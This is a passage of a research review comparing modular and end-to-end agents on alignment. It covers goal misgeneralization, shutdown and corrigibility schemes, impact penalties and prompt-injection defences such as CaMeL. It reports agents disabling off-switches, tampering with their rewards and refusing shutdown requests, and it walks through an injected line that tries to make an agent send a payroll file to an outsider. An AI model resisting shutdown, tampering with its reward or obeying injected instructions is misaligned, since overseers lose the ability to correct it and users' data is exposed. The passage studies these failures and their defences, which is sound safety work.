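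Some of the disagreement is about what "search" means. The essay counts a process as search only to the extent that it evaluates many candidates, while Wentworth counts any general method that takes in a goal and returns a plan. The rest is an empirical question about which algorithms gradient descent finds, and there is little evidence so far. Leela's look-ahead is some evidence against the essay, but looking ahead is unusually valuable in chess, and researchers who looked for explicit search in a Sokoban network did not find it. The essay allows for exceptions such as randomised mazes, where there are few shortcuts to learn.

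If the essay is right, the case for modular agents is weaker, because a written objective would protect against something that seldom happens and coded search might introduce a danger that training would have avoided. The author suspects that search is more brittle than learned heuristics and more likely to fail catastrophically in new situations, so an end-to-end agent might be safer than a program with "explicit search over simple, brittle objectives". The author marks the idea as speculative and doesn't mention that people can inspect a coded search. Still, coding a planner guarantees that the agent contains an optimizer, which training might not produce.

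### The agent that ran past the coin

A network can competently pursue the wrong goal without any inner search. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) use the term for a failure in which a learned program does well in training but competently pursues an undesired goal in new situations, even though the designers specified the reward correctly. This is the failure a written objective ought to prevent most directly.

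The best-known demonstrations are now several years old and involve small networks in simple video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent trained with a model-free method on CoinRun, a game in which the agent dodges obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

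Other tests gave similar results. A mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner of a maze went to that corner when the cheese was somewhere else. An agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another agent, rewarded for opening chests with keys, trained where chests were plentiful. When keys were plentiful instead, it went out of its way to collect more keys than it could use.

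Langosco and colleagues say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization. It shows how the agents behaved, and a network with no internal search could have behaved the same way. The results therefore support the general worry about learned goals but provide little evidence about mesa-optimizers.

The most useful finding for modular design is that the CoinRun agent's policy network apparently learned to move right while its critic learned to value getting to the wall at the end of the level, although both were trained on the same correct reward. The policy network chose the agent's actions, and the critic estimated values during training. The critic gave high values to states at the end of the level, with no discernible difference whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate peaked just before the wall, but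 the agent kept going in all 114 trials where it reached the wall.

A modular agent with the rule "10 points for touching the coin" would have done better if its world model recognised a coin in an unfamiliar place and its search reached far enough to find it. With a shorter search, the agent would have to rely on its critic. If that critic resembled the one in the experiment, the agent would head for the wall even though its written rule was correct. A MuZero-style planner would be at greater risk of this error, because it also learns to predict the reward and might predict one at the wall.

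Adding components to a planner can catch some of these errors. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes planners that propose a target and then evaluate it with a separate estimator, which can reject a target that reflects the wrong goal. This is an advantage of separation, but the estimator is also learned and can make its own mistakes in unfamiliar situations.

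Better training data can help end-to-end agents as well. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, but such a small share isn't always enough. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games and varied the share of levels in which the intended goal and an easier proxy called for different behaviour. With ordinary training, the agents kept pursuing the proxy until the share reached about 10% in two of the games and 1% in the third. Their theory explains why rare levels have so little influence. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and only one level in a thousand separates the goals, an agent that always follows the proxy loses at most 0.001 on average, a loss so small that imperfect training may never correct the behaviour.

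They also tried choosing the training levels by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score on a level. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so it gets more practice on those levels. In the version of the game with cheese in the corner, every regret-based method they tried worked when only 1% of the underlying levels separated the goals. The best method worked in all three games at every non-zero share of such levels they tested, down to one in 100,000. But it relied on calculating the best possible score exactly, which is rarely possible outside a simple maze. With estimated scores, the same method did worse than ordinary training in the game with keys and chests.

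These results reduce the difference between the two designs but don't eliminate it. Regret-based training needs levels where the goals lead to different behavior, and it assumes that the reward is reliable in those levels. A designer who uses it still has to write down the right objective and trust that the network will learn it in training.

### When the written objective is wrong

A modular agent that follows its written objective perfectly can still do the wrong thing. The delivery robot's designers left fresh paint out of its formula, so the planner will send the robot across a newly painted floor whenever that is the shortest dry route. This is not an inner alignment failure, because the search, the map and the formula all work as designed.

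Omissions from a written objective are hard to make harmless. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a result by Joar Skalse and colleagues about pairs of reward functions, such as the one that designers wrote and the one that they meant. The pair is unhackable if no change of policy can raise the written score while lowering the intended one. When an agent can choose from all policies, including those that pick actions at random, two functions that rank policies differently can be unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same score. The result is less restrictive when the agent can choose only from a limited set of policies, and it doesn't show that a planner will find the harmful change. But it means that a nearly correct objective offers no general guarantee that raising the written score won't lower the intended one.

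Improving the rest of the planner can make the problem worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner whose reward model is systematically biased. A more accurate model of how actions change the world would prevent clumsy mistakes, but it would also help the planner reach the wrong goal. The same reasoning applies to a badly written objective. Both kinds of error can also occur together. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* notes that designers may specify a goal imperfectly, and the network may then learn a goal that differs from the one they specified.

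Writing down the objective lets people find some mistakes before the agent acts. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot whose mesa-objective is the number of times it has swept a dusty floor. It cleans well until it gets a chance to scatter the dust and sweep it up again. If an engineer had written that objective into a planner, the robot would still scatter dust, but a colleague reading the code could have spotted the loophole first. This kind of review works much less well when the cost term is itself a trained network, like the one Byrnes describes.

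## How do shutdown and low-impact methods use a separate objective and world model?

Reviewers will miss some faults in a written objective, so operators need to be able to stop an agent and correct its objective later. They also want the agent to do little lasting damage before then. Researchers have proposed methods for both, mostly in theory or in small simulated worlds. Most of these methods assume that engineers can edit the agent's reward function and query its world model. Engineers can also turn some of the methods into training rewards for an end-to-end agent, but this gives weaker protection.

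### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it accepts or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or shut it down. It must also not deceive or manipulate them, must repair or at least report broken safety measures, and must ensure that any agents it builds are corrigible too. Because of instrumental convergence, most objectives give an agent reasons to do the opposite.

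In a small model of the shutdown problem, the agent acts, the programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the agent acts again. The agent has two utility functions. U_N scores how well it does its normal task, and U_S scores how well it shuts down. The obvious design uses U_S if the programmers press the button and U_N if they don't.

An agent has a reason to interfere with its shutdown button when finishing its task and shutting down on command are worth different amounts to it. Suppose it expects 10 from its task. If shutting down is worth only 2, it gains by keeping people away from the button. If shutting down is worth 20, it gains by getting somebody to press the button, and it might do something harmful to provoke them. Engineers could try to set the two values equal in advance, but the value the agent expects from its task changes as it works.

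Utility indifference, a technique that Soares and colleagues adapt from Stuart Armstrong, corrects the balance for each action:

U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a₁) if somebody does

f(a₁) = E[U_N | no press, a₁] − E[U_S | press, a₁]

Here a₁ is the agent's first action. The term f adds the utility the agent would have expected without the press and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If these values are 10 and 2, f is 8. If the first rises to 50, f rises to 48. Expected utility is therefore always the same with or without the press, so the agent won't give up any task value to make a press more or less likely.

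To calculate f, the program needs U_N and U_S as separate functions, and a world model that predicts what would happen with and without a press of the shutdown button. In an end-to-end agent, designers can add such a term only to the training reward.

Indifference also has two serious faults. The first concerns agents that build other agents. Suppose the agent is writing control software for heavy machinery on a building site, and making the machines stop on a shutdown command would take a little extra work. If the agent skips that work, U_S falls in the case where somebody presses the button, but f rises by exactly the same amount. The agent therefore won't do even slightly inconvenient work to keep its machines under control.

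The other fault is that the agent can "manage the news". Soares and colleagues imagine a coin toss worth 10 to the agent if it lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss has an expected value of 5. But suppose the agent first builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10, and f gives the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore has a reason to shut itself down whenever it is unlucky. Soares and colleagues think a different way of calculating the expectation might fix this, but they consider the problem with the machines harder.

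They also point out that somebody has to write U_S. If an agent is halfway through putting up a building, stopping at once could endanger people nearby, while taking it down safely might keep parts of the agent running for days.

### The off-switch game

An alternative is to make the agent unsure of its objective, so that a person's attempt to stop it tells it something useful. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model a robot that tries to maximise a human's utility without knowing exactly what it is. The robot can act at once and bypass its off switch, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action or switches the robot off. The robot's incentive to wait is

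Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

where U is the value of the action to the human and π(U) is the probability that the human allows it.

Suppose the robot assigns an action a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 2. If the human always decides correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human stops the action in the bad case, which then yields 0. Δ is therefore 6 − 2 = 4, and the robot waits. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human is rational, Δ is never negative, and is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad.

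If the human in this example chooses wrongly with probability *q*, waiting is worth 6 − 10*q*, and the robot bypasses the switch once *q* exceeds 40%. If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, it tolerates an error rate of only 5%. The robot defers only while the human is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. This is sensible in the paper's example of a self-driving car with a toddler on board, but it is dangerous when a robot is confident and mistaken, because that is when people most need the switch.

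Designers can't solve this by making the robot as unsure as possible, because a robot that knows too little about what people want is of little use to them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss grows as the robot gets more actions to choose from. They also warn that if the robot can learn about the human's wishes in some other way, it may disable the switch, learn about them that way and then decide for itself.

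Soares and colleagues had already objected that an agent's uncertainty protects people only from mistakes the agent thinks it might be making. In their example, an agent told to maximise people's inner satisfaction might be unsure whether stimulants or opiates work better, and people's reactions would help it find out. But it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because it has no doubt about the goal.

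Engineers can know whether a robot will defer only if they can read the probabilities it gives to different objectives and its model of how people's decisions depend on what they want. A trained network might contain something similar, but engineers couldn't simply look up how confident it was. *The Oversight Game* (2025) drops this requirement. Its agent learns from rewards when to act alone and when to ask, and its setup includes the original game as a special case. Whether the agent asks then depends on what it learned in training, which is harder to check in advance.

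### Planning with the current reward function

Operators may want to correct an agent's objective and leave it running. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, ask when an agent would interfere with this. In their example, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds around a grid and receives

reward = *d* × diamonds in the goal area + *r* × rocks in the goal area

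where *d* and *r* are each 1 or −1. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts with the values the wrong way round. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects them. The agent can also flip either value itself by stepping on a certain square. An ordinary reinforcement learner, which maximises the reward it will receive, sets both values to 1 and collects everything.

Everitt and colleagues analyse a planner that scores every predicted state with its current reward function. At time *k* it maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₖ) over future steps *t*, where θₖ holds the current values of *d* and *r*. The ordinary learner maximises the sum of R(sₜ; θₜ), which it can raise by changing θ. Flipping *d* or *r* does not by itself raise the sum for the planner that uses θₖ.

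The planner might still protect its current reward function from the user, depending on how it predicts its own future actions. If it predicts that a corrected version of itself would act differently, it avoids the user and keeps gathering rocks. If it plans as though it will always follow its current reward function, it has no reason to avoid the user or to step on the squares, so the user corrects it and it gathers diamonds. But it also has no reason to protect its reward function from accidents.

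Of the methods here, this one depends most directly on a modular design. The planner must apply the reward function to states that exist only in its world model, and operators must be able to replace that function while the agent runs. MuZero's search wouldn't be enough, because its objective is learned. Some model-free algorithms may come close to the same behavior, however. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally ignore future changes to its reward function, because it learns the value of the best next action even when the agent will take a different one. *The Veto Variable* cautions that a related guarantee, for agents that learn as if nobody had interrupted them, covers only certain algorithms and holds only in the limit of learning.

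In *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019), by contrast, the agent protects its reward function, but that function already contains the terms that make the agent accept shutdown. The paper proves that the agent is corrigible in a broad range of simulated worlds that meet certain conditions. Because the agent protects its reward function, it is more important to get the shutdown terms right from the start.

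An agent could also leave its reward function unchanged but feed it misleading input. In another version of the grid, the agent can tape pictures of diamonds to its own camera. One remedy is to score what the agent believes about the world instead of what its camera shows, but then the reward function has to decode the world model's internal states. One model might store 90% confidence in a fact as (0.9, 0.1) and a retrained one as (0.1, 0.9), so an unchanged reward function would reward the opposite behaviour. LeCun's immutable cost terms have the same weakness.

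Everitt and colleagues reach these results by analysing causal diagrams and leave most of the testing to later work. Their methods remove a reason to tamper with the objective but don't improve a bad objective.

### Charging for side effects

Even an agent that accepts correction may already have broken something by the time anyone corrects it. An impact penalty reduces this risk by charging the agent for changes that its task doesn't require. In the general form that Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe, the agent receives

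reward − β × d(s, s′)

where *s* is the state the agent has produced, *s′* is a baseline state for comparison, *d* measures how far apart they are, and β sets the size of the charge. A robot should walk round a vase that stands in its way, but it must break eggs to make an omelette. A suitable β makes breaking the vase too expensive without ruling out the omelette.

Their measure, relative reachability, is the average loss of access to other states:

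d(s, s′) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(s′, x) − R(s, x), 0)

The sum runs over all |S| possible states *x*. R(s, x) is 1 if the agent is already at *x*, less if *x* is many steps away, and 0 if the agent can't get there. A simpler penalty that depended only on whether the agent can return to the baseline would be the same for one broken vase as for a hundred. Relative reachability needs a world model that can compare every pair of states, which limits the exact version to very small worlds.

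Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, replace reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), gives the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions, which can be random, and charges it for changing how well it could pursue them. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, use, the agent's reward for action *a* in state *s* is

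R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − (λ/n) × Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Here R is the ordinary reward, *n* is the number of auxiliary goals, ∅ is doing nothing, and λ is the penalty weight. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the agent could expect to earn on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a* in state *s*.

The delivery robot whose designers forgot about fresh paint can choose plan A, which is worth 10 and crosses the paint, or plan B, which is worth 9 and goes around it. One of three auxiliary goals happens to depend on the condition of the floor, and plan A cuts its attainable value from 5 to 0. No other attainable value changes under either plan, so the mean change for plan A is 5/3. Plan A therefore scores 10 − 5λ/3, while plan B still scores 9. The robot prefers plan B once λ exceeds 0.6, although nobody told it to avoid paint. If none of the three goals had depended on the floor, the penalty would have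 been zero.

The right weight λ depends on how the designers scale the penalty. The 2019 version divides the total change by the total value attainable after doing nothing. If that value is 5 for each of the three goals, plan A's penalty is 5/15, and the robot switches away from plan A only when λ exceeds 3.

AUP needs an ordinary reward that engineers can add a term to, and estimates of the auxiliary values. It doesn't strictly need a world model, because an agent can learn those estimates from experience. The gridworld experiments tested what difference a model makes.

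### What happened in the gridworlds

A penalty's effects depend heavily on its baseline. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalized even for changes it didn't cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this baseline in a simulated sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. With either relative reachability or AUP as the penalty, the agent took the dish off the belt so that nobody could eat it.

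Comparing the present with a world where the agent had never acted avoids this, but it can cause offsetting. In another test, the agent earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell and broke. In the comparison world the vase was broken, so an intact vase counted as a side effect. With most penalties of this kind, the agent saved the vase, collected the reward and put it back on the belt to break.

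The stepwise baseline compares each action with doing nothing at that step only. With this baseline, relative reachability and AUP produced near-optimal behaviour in all three of Krakovna and colleagues' main tests, averaged over 20 runs. The agents learned by trial and error, but the program used a perfect simulator to work out what would have happened if they had done nothing.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli ran a similar comparison in five small worlds. Each agent had to reach a goal (or, in one world, save a vase) without causing a particular side effect. They gave the agent 1 point for completing the task and subtracted 2 points for the side effect, but the agent never saw this penalty. All the agents except the two marked as model-free planned nine steps ahead with a perfect world model.

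| Agent | Leaves crate out of corner | Avoids a person | Leaves off-switch alone | Doesn't put vase back | Doesn't block a pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, model-free | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, planning | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, model-free | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| AUP, starting-state baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| AUP, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass |
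| AUP, charging only for losses | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Relative reachability, never-acted baseline | Pass | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass |

The default was 30 random auxiliary goals, but as few as five were enough. This suggests that an action that spoils one goal tends to spoil many others.

The off-switch column is the most relevant to corrigibility. The episode ended after two steps unless the agent disabled the switch. An agent penalized only for losing abilities has no reason to leave the switch alone, because staying on gives it more abilities than being off. AUP also penalizes gains in ability, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this discourages useful changes too.

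The model-free version penalizes gains too, but it still disabled the switch. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay on, which earns 1 point per step. With the experiment's discount factor of 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250 points. Doing nothing now is worth 249, because the agent could still disable the switch at the next step. The model-free agent compares only these two values, so its penalty is 1. The planner uses its world model to simulate doing nothing until the agent is shut off, when the goal is worth 0, so its penalty is about 250. Both agents used the same learned auxiliary values, so the result is good evidence that explicit look-ahead made the difference, though only in a tiny world with a perfect model.

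The starting-state baseline failed in the table above, but Krakovna and colleagues found that agents penalized against that baseline left the off-switch alone. The stepwise baseline isn't always safe either. In a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment leads to a crash, so the agent would get no penalty for spilling coffee over the seats. A better baseline might be "keep following the road", but engineers would have to choose one for each task.

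Agents that build other agents are a problem here too. AUP measures what the agent itself could achieve. In principle, the agent could build a powerful helper to pursue the main goal while barely changing what it could achieve itself, and the penalty might then be small.

### SafeLife and penalties used only in training

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli tested AUP without an explicit world model in a much larger world, SafeLife. The game is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns points for creating or removing certain cells. It can also wreck patterns of green cells, which doesn't affect its reward. The side-effect score measures how far the green cells end up from where they would have been without the agent.

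The agent spent its first 100,000 steps moving at random, while a second network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. That number became the only auxiliary reward. The agent then spent a million steps learning how well it could pursue this reward and 3.9 million steps training on the main task with the AUP penalty. The researchers compared it with agents trained by PPO, a common model-free algorithm, on the ordinary reward alone. They used eight levels at a time and averaged over repeated runs.

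| Task | Side effects compared with PPO | Reward compared with PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Create grey cells | 28% | Higher |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About the same |
| Create grey cells among more green ones | 63% | Lower |
| Create grey cells while yellow ones appear at random | 39% | 111% |

AUP reduced side effects on every task, usually without lowering reward. A simpler penalty for any difference from the starting state reduced them more than AUP did in the second and third tasks. But in the fourth, where cells kept appearing on their own, the agent trained with this simpler penalty usually got no reward. The main experiments gradually raised AUP's penalty weight, λ, to 0.1. At 0.5 the agent became more cautious, and above that it stopped moving.

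The penalty shaped these agents' policies during training, but the trained agents never calculated it. When one chose an action, no part of it compared that action with doing nothing. Making the agent more cautious would have required retraining it, as with the delivery robot's network. If the network had learned a different goal that happened to fit the penalised reward during training, the penalty would not restrain it in a new situation.

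The main tests used the same levels as training, so they give little evidence about new ones. Side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels, though AUP still did better than PPO when every episode had a new level. A training penalty also doesn't prevent serious mistakes during training.

Engineers could keep applying the penalty after training by scoring each proposed action with the learned auxiliary values. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) extends AUP to other kinds of scoring function and adjusts λ as results come in, which guarantees a limit on how often bad outcomes occur in the long run. This guarantee could be valuable where failures are frequent and small, but less so where a single failure would be a disaster.

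### Ranked objectives and incomplete preferences

A large enough task reward can outweigh a weighted penalty, just as it can outweigh LeCun's guardrail costs. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) avoids this by giving the agent several separate objectives in a strict order, so that no amount of task reward can make up for a loss on a safety objective ranked above it. The safety objectives include truthfulness, a working off-switch and a form of AUP based on the agent's beliefs. The agent uses its world model to test the switch. The switch works in a given state if, after the agent waits there and a human orders it to turn off, the agent ends up off.

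This design needs explicit objectives because engineers must keep them separate to rank them. But under a strict ranking, any difference in a higher objective outweighs everything below it, so a tiny error in estimating that objective could decide what the agent does. Nayebi's single-step analysis leaves out agents that build other agents, which the paper covers in its multi-step settings. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) makes a broader case for rankings of this kind ("non-Archimedean" means that no quantity of a lower good adds up to a higher one).

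Elliott Thornley's *The shutdown problem* proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences. An agent has an incomplete preference between two options if it prefers neither, and still prefers neither after one of them is slightly improved. An indifferent agent would prefer the improved option. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) states the condition as having preferences only between histories of the same length. Such an agent prefers four coins to three if both games last five steps. It has no preference between three coins in five steps and eight coins in ten, so it has no reason to give up coins to delay shutdown.

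This approach doesn't need an explicit objective. Cullen and colleagues, whose work the 2026 paper describes, trained agents in gridworlds where pressing a button delayed shutdown. They reduced the reward for coins if an agent kept choosing games of the same length, so it learned to choose between lengths at random while still collecting as many coins as it could within each. The researchers then measured how evenly the agent chose and how well it collected coins. These behavioural measurements can't confirm that the agent would choose the same way when much more was at stake.

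The same limit applies to predicting whether an end-to-end agent will accept shutdown, unless researchers learn to read and edit an objective inside its network. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes shutdown tests easier to run by inserting a shutdown request into recordings of agents at work. The agent can check that the request is genuine before it decides whether to stop. Some agents kept working, and the reasons they gave included putting the task first. These tests show only whether an agent refused to shut down during the recorded tasks, whereas an engineer with a written objective could calculate how valuable a task would have to be for the agent to refuse.

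## What has separating the planner achieved in language-model agents?

Developers have tested separate planning in language-model agents more broadly than anyone has tested the shutdown and impact methods. They have moved parts of the planning out of the model and measured the results on scheduling, office and robot tasks. In some systems, the model translates the task and a classical planner does the planning. In others, the model proposes plans and separate programs check them. In a more recent approach, the model writes its whole plan as a program before the agent reads anything an outsider could have tampered with.

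### Translating the task for a classical planner

Classical planners read the Planning Domain Definition Language, or PDDL, which splits a planning problem into two files. The domain file defines the actions with their conditions and effects, and serves as a hand-written world model. The problem file lists the objects, the starting state and the goal.

In *LLM+P*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) had a language model write only the problem file. An expert first supplies the domain file and one example task in both English and PDDL. A user then describes a new task in plain words, and GPT-4 turns the description into a problem file. The classical planner Fast Downward searches for a plan, and GPT-4 translates it into English. The researchers tested this on 20 tasks in each of seven domains, with a search limit of 200 seconds. The table gives the share of tasks that ended in a correct plan,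 whether or not it was the shortest.

| Domain | GPT-4 alone | LLM+P |
|---|---|---|
| Mixing cocktails | 0% | 100% |
| Stacking blocks | 30% | 90% |
| Painting floor tiles | 0% | 0% |
| Carrying objects between rooms | 50% | 100% |
| Storing crates | 25% | 85% |
| Building towers | 0% | 20% |
| Changing tyres | 15% | 90% |

When GPT-4 failed on its own, it was usually because it ignored the conditions that must hold before an action can be taken. In the cocktail tasks, for example, it reused shot glasses without cleaning them. When LLM+P failed, it was usually because GPT-4 had written a faulty problem file. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved nothing.

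Most classical planners are sound and complete. Soundness means that, according to the two files, every action in a returned plan is possible when its turn comes and the plan reaches the goal. Completeness means that the planner finds a plan if one exists, given enough time. Neither property guarantees that the files describe the real task. If the delivery robot's domain file doesn't mention that closed doors block the way, the planner can return a provably valid route through a closed door. If a user asks for parcels to go to two flats and the model writes down only one, the planner will return a plan that delivers only one parcel.

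Some translation errors are harmless because they make the problem unsolvable, so the planner finds no plan. This happened in the floor-tile tasks, where GPT-4 left out which tiles were connected. Errors that produce a different but solvable problem are worse, because nothing warns the user. *Planetarium* (2024), a benchmark for this kind of translation, suggests that such errors were common. About 94% of the descriptions GPT-4o wrote looked valid, but only about 25% were correct. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that 25% to 34% were correct on the same benchmark, though it cites earlier work and doesn't test new models.

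Newer models do much better when they have to translate only the goal. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models released in 2025 on 90 goals from video game testing and standard planning domains. Experts had written the domain files, and the starting state can be read from the game. The models were right 92% to 96% of the time. Half the goals couldn't be expressed in the domain, but each model still wrote a formal goal for two to four of those 45. In a real system, the planner would then have pursued a goal the user hadn't asked for. Balyo and colleagues also say that language models can't yet replace experts in writing domain files.

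*PDDLCoder* (2026) describes an agent that revises its own translation, writing a formal description and then analysing and correcting it over several rounds. On 106 problems from four domains held back for testing, 89.6% of its attempts led to plans that a simulated environment accepted as applicable. Adapted versions of earlier translation methods reached at most 45.3%, and language models that planned directly reached at most 74.5%. The simulator is a useful independent check because a plan made from a wrong description would still be valid under that description.

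### Proposing plans and checking them

*LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) proposes a larger role for language models than translation. It considers them unreliable planners but good sources of ideas. In its LLM-Modulo design, the model proposes a complete plan, and programs called critics check it. Hard critics check requirements such as budgets, timing and the conditions for each action. Soft critics assess qualities such as style, and may be language models. If the plan fails a hard critic's check, the system sends the criticisms back to the model and asks for another plan. The loop ends when a plan passes all the hard critics' checks or the system runs out of rounds.

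Every plan the system returns is guaranteed to satisfy the hard critics. The value of this guarantee depends on whether the critics are correct and cover everything that matters. The system may not return a plan, because the model may never propose a good one.

In the early tests, GPT-4 alone produced an executable plan that reached the goal only about 12% of the time. With feedback from VAL, a standard program for checking PDDL plans, it solved 82% of block-stacking problems within 15 rounds and 70% of logistics problems. It solved only about 10% of the block-stacking problems when the researchers disguised the names in them, since a checker can't help much if the model doesn't produce good candidate plans. Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues then tested the design on four scheduling benchmarks, with up to ten rounds of checking, in *Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (2024).

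| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed travel itineraries | 8% | 24% | 4% | 25% |
| Trips through several cities | 3% | 40% | 39% | 47% |
| Meeting friends around a city | 49% | 60% | 57% | 70% |
| Finding a time for a meeting | 56% | 83% | 73% | 89% |

These are large gains, but the critics came from the benchmarks' own checking code, which someone planning a real trip wouldn't have. The critics could also miss part of the task. In the third benchmark, the aim is to meet as many friends as possible, but the critics check only the plan's format and whether each meeting is feasible, so a plan to meet one friend would pass even if there was time to meet five.

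Gundawar and colleagues found that GPT-4-Turbo could write critics that, after minor repairs, worked as well as the existing ones. This saves labour, but the guarantee then depends on code written by a language model, so people need to review it. Repeated checking can also be expensive. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) reports that four rounds of trip planning with OpenAI's o1 cost $535.

Later language models can plan, contrary to earlier claims. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new PDDL problems in eight domains. GPT-3.5 solved none and GPT-5 solved 205. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, more than the 234 solved by the best classical planner in the comparison, although it used far more computation.

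This removes much of the original reason for handing the search to another program, but there is still a reason to use a separate checker. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL, because a language model can still return an invalid plan for a problem it seems to have solved. Their test was in effect LLM-Modulo with a single round. Gemini failed on 115 problems, and without a checker a user could not have reliably told its bad plans from its good ones.

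### Planning before reading untrusted data

A checker that tests only whether a plan reaches its goal doesn't protect against an attacker who changes the goal. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker hides instructions in a web page, email or document, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. Filters and extra training make these attacks harder but don't guarantee protection.

In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) recommend restricting agents so that untrusted text can't trigger any action with harmful side effects. One of their patterns is plan-then-execute, in which the model fixes its list of actions before it sees any outside data. Another is the dual-LLM pattern, which they credit to Simon Willison. A privileged model plans and can use tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined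 model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, a system that researchers at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, combines these ideas. Its privileged model writes the plan as a Python program. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks security policies before each tool call.

Suppose a user asks the agent to send the meeting notes to the client. The privileged model sees only this request and descriptions of the available tools. It might write:

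```
address = contacts.find("client")
notes = files.read("meeting notes")
text = quarantined_model("Turn these notes into an email", notes)
email.send(to=address, body=text)
```

If someone with access to the notes adds a line telling the agent to send the payroll file to an outside address, an ordinary agent would read that line before choosing its next action and might obey it. CaMeL chooses its actions before it reads the notes.

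| Step | Who carries it out | What the added line can change |
|---|---|---|
| Write the program | Privileged model | Nothing, because this model never sees the notes |
| Find the client's address | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Open the notes | Interpreter | Nothing |
| Write the email | Quarantined model | The text of the email |
| Send the email | Interpreter, after checking the policies | The text, but not the recipient or the number of emails |

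The document can therefore no longer influence the choice of actions, but it can still make the email false or offensive, and the interpreter would send that email.

The result also depends on how the privileged model writes the program. If the client's address appears only in the notes, the program has to call the quarantined model to extract it, and the added line could supply a different one. The interpreter would record that the address came from an untrusted document, so a policy could block the email, which would otherwise go to the attacker.

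Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, state the guarantee as keeping the agent's actions within a plan determined by the user's instruction and other trusted information, such as tool descriptions. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the interpreter takes, but can't add a new one. The interpreter also enforces any policies the operators have chosen.

The guarantee does not cover malicious instructions the user has pasted into the request, or errors the privileged model makes in interpreting an honest request. That model is still a trained network, and CaMeL protects its plan from outsiders but does not show that the plan is good. The program is short and readable, though, so operators can inspect it before it runs. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) describes a version in which software checks the finished plan against fixed security policies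 before the agent may act, and recommends adding other controls.

CaMeL also lacks a mathematical proof that its interpreter tracks data correctly. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) identifies gaps in that tracking and presents an alternative with machine-checked proofs. CaMeL's guarantee also covers only a single agent. When agents pass work to one another, one agent's untrusted data can become part of another's instructions.

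### What the protection costs

An agent that plans in advance can't adapt freely to what it finds. It can't safely carry out a request such as "do whatever this email asks", because the email determines the actions. Even in ordinary tasks, the privileged model has to write code to handle data it hasn't seen, so developers must describe the format of everything a tool might return.

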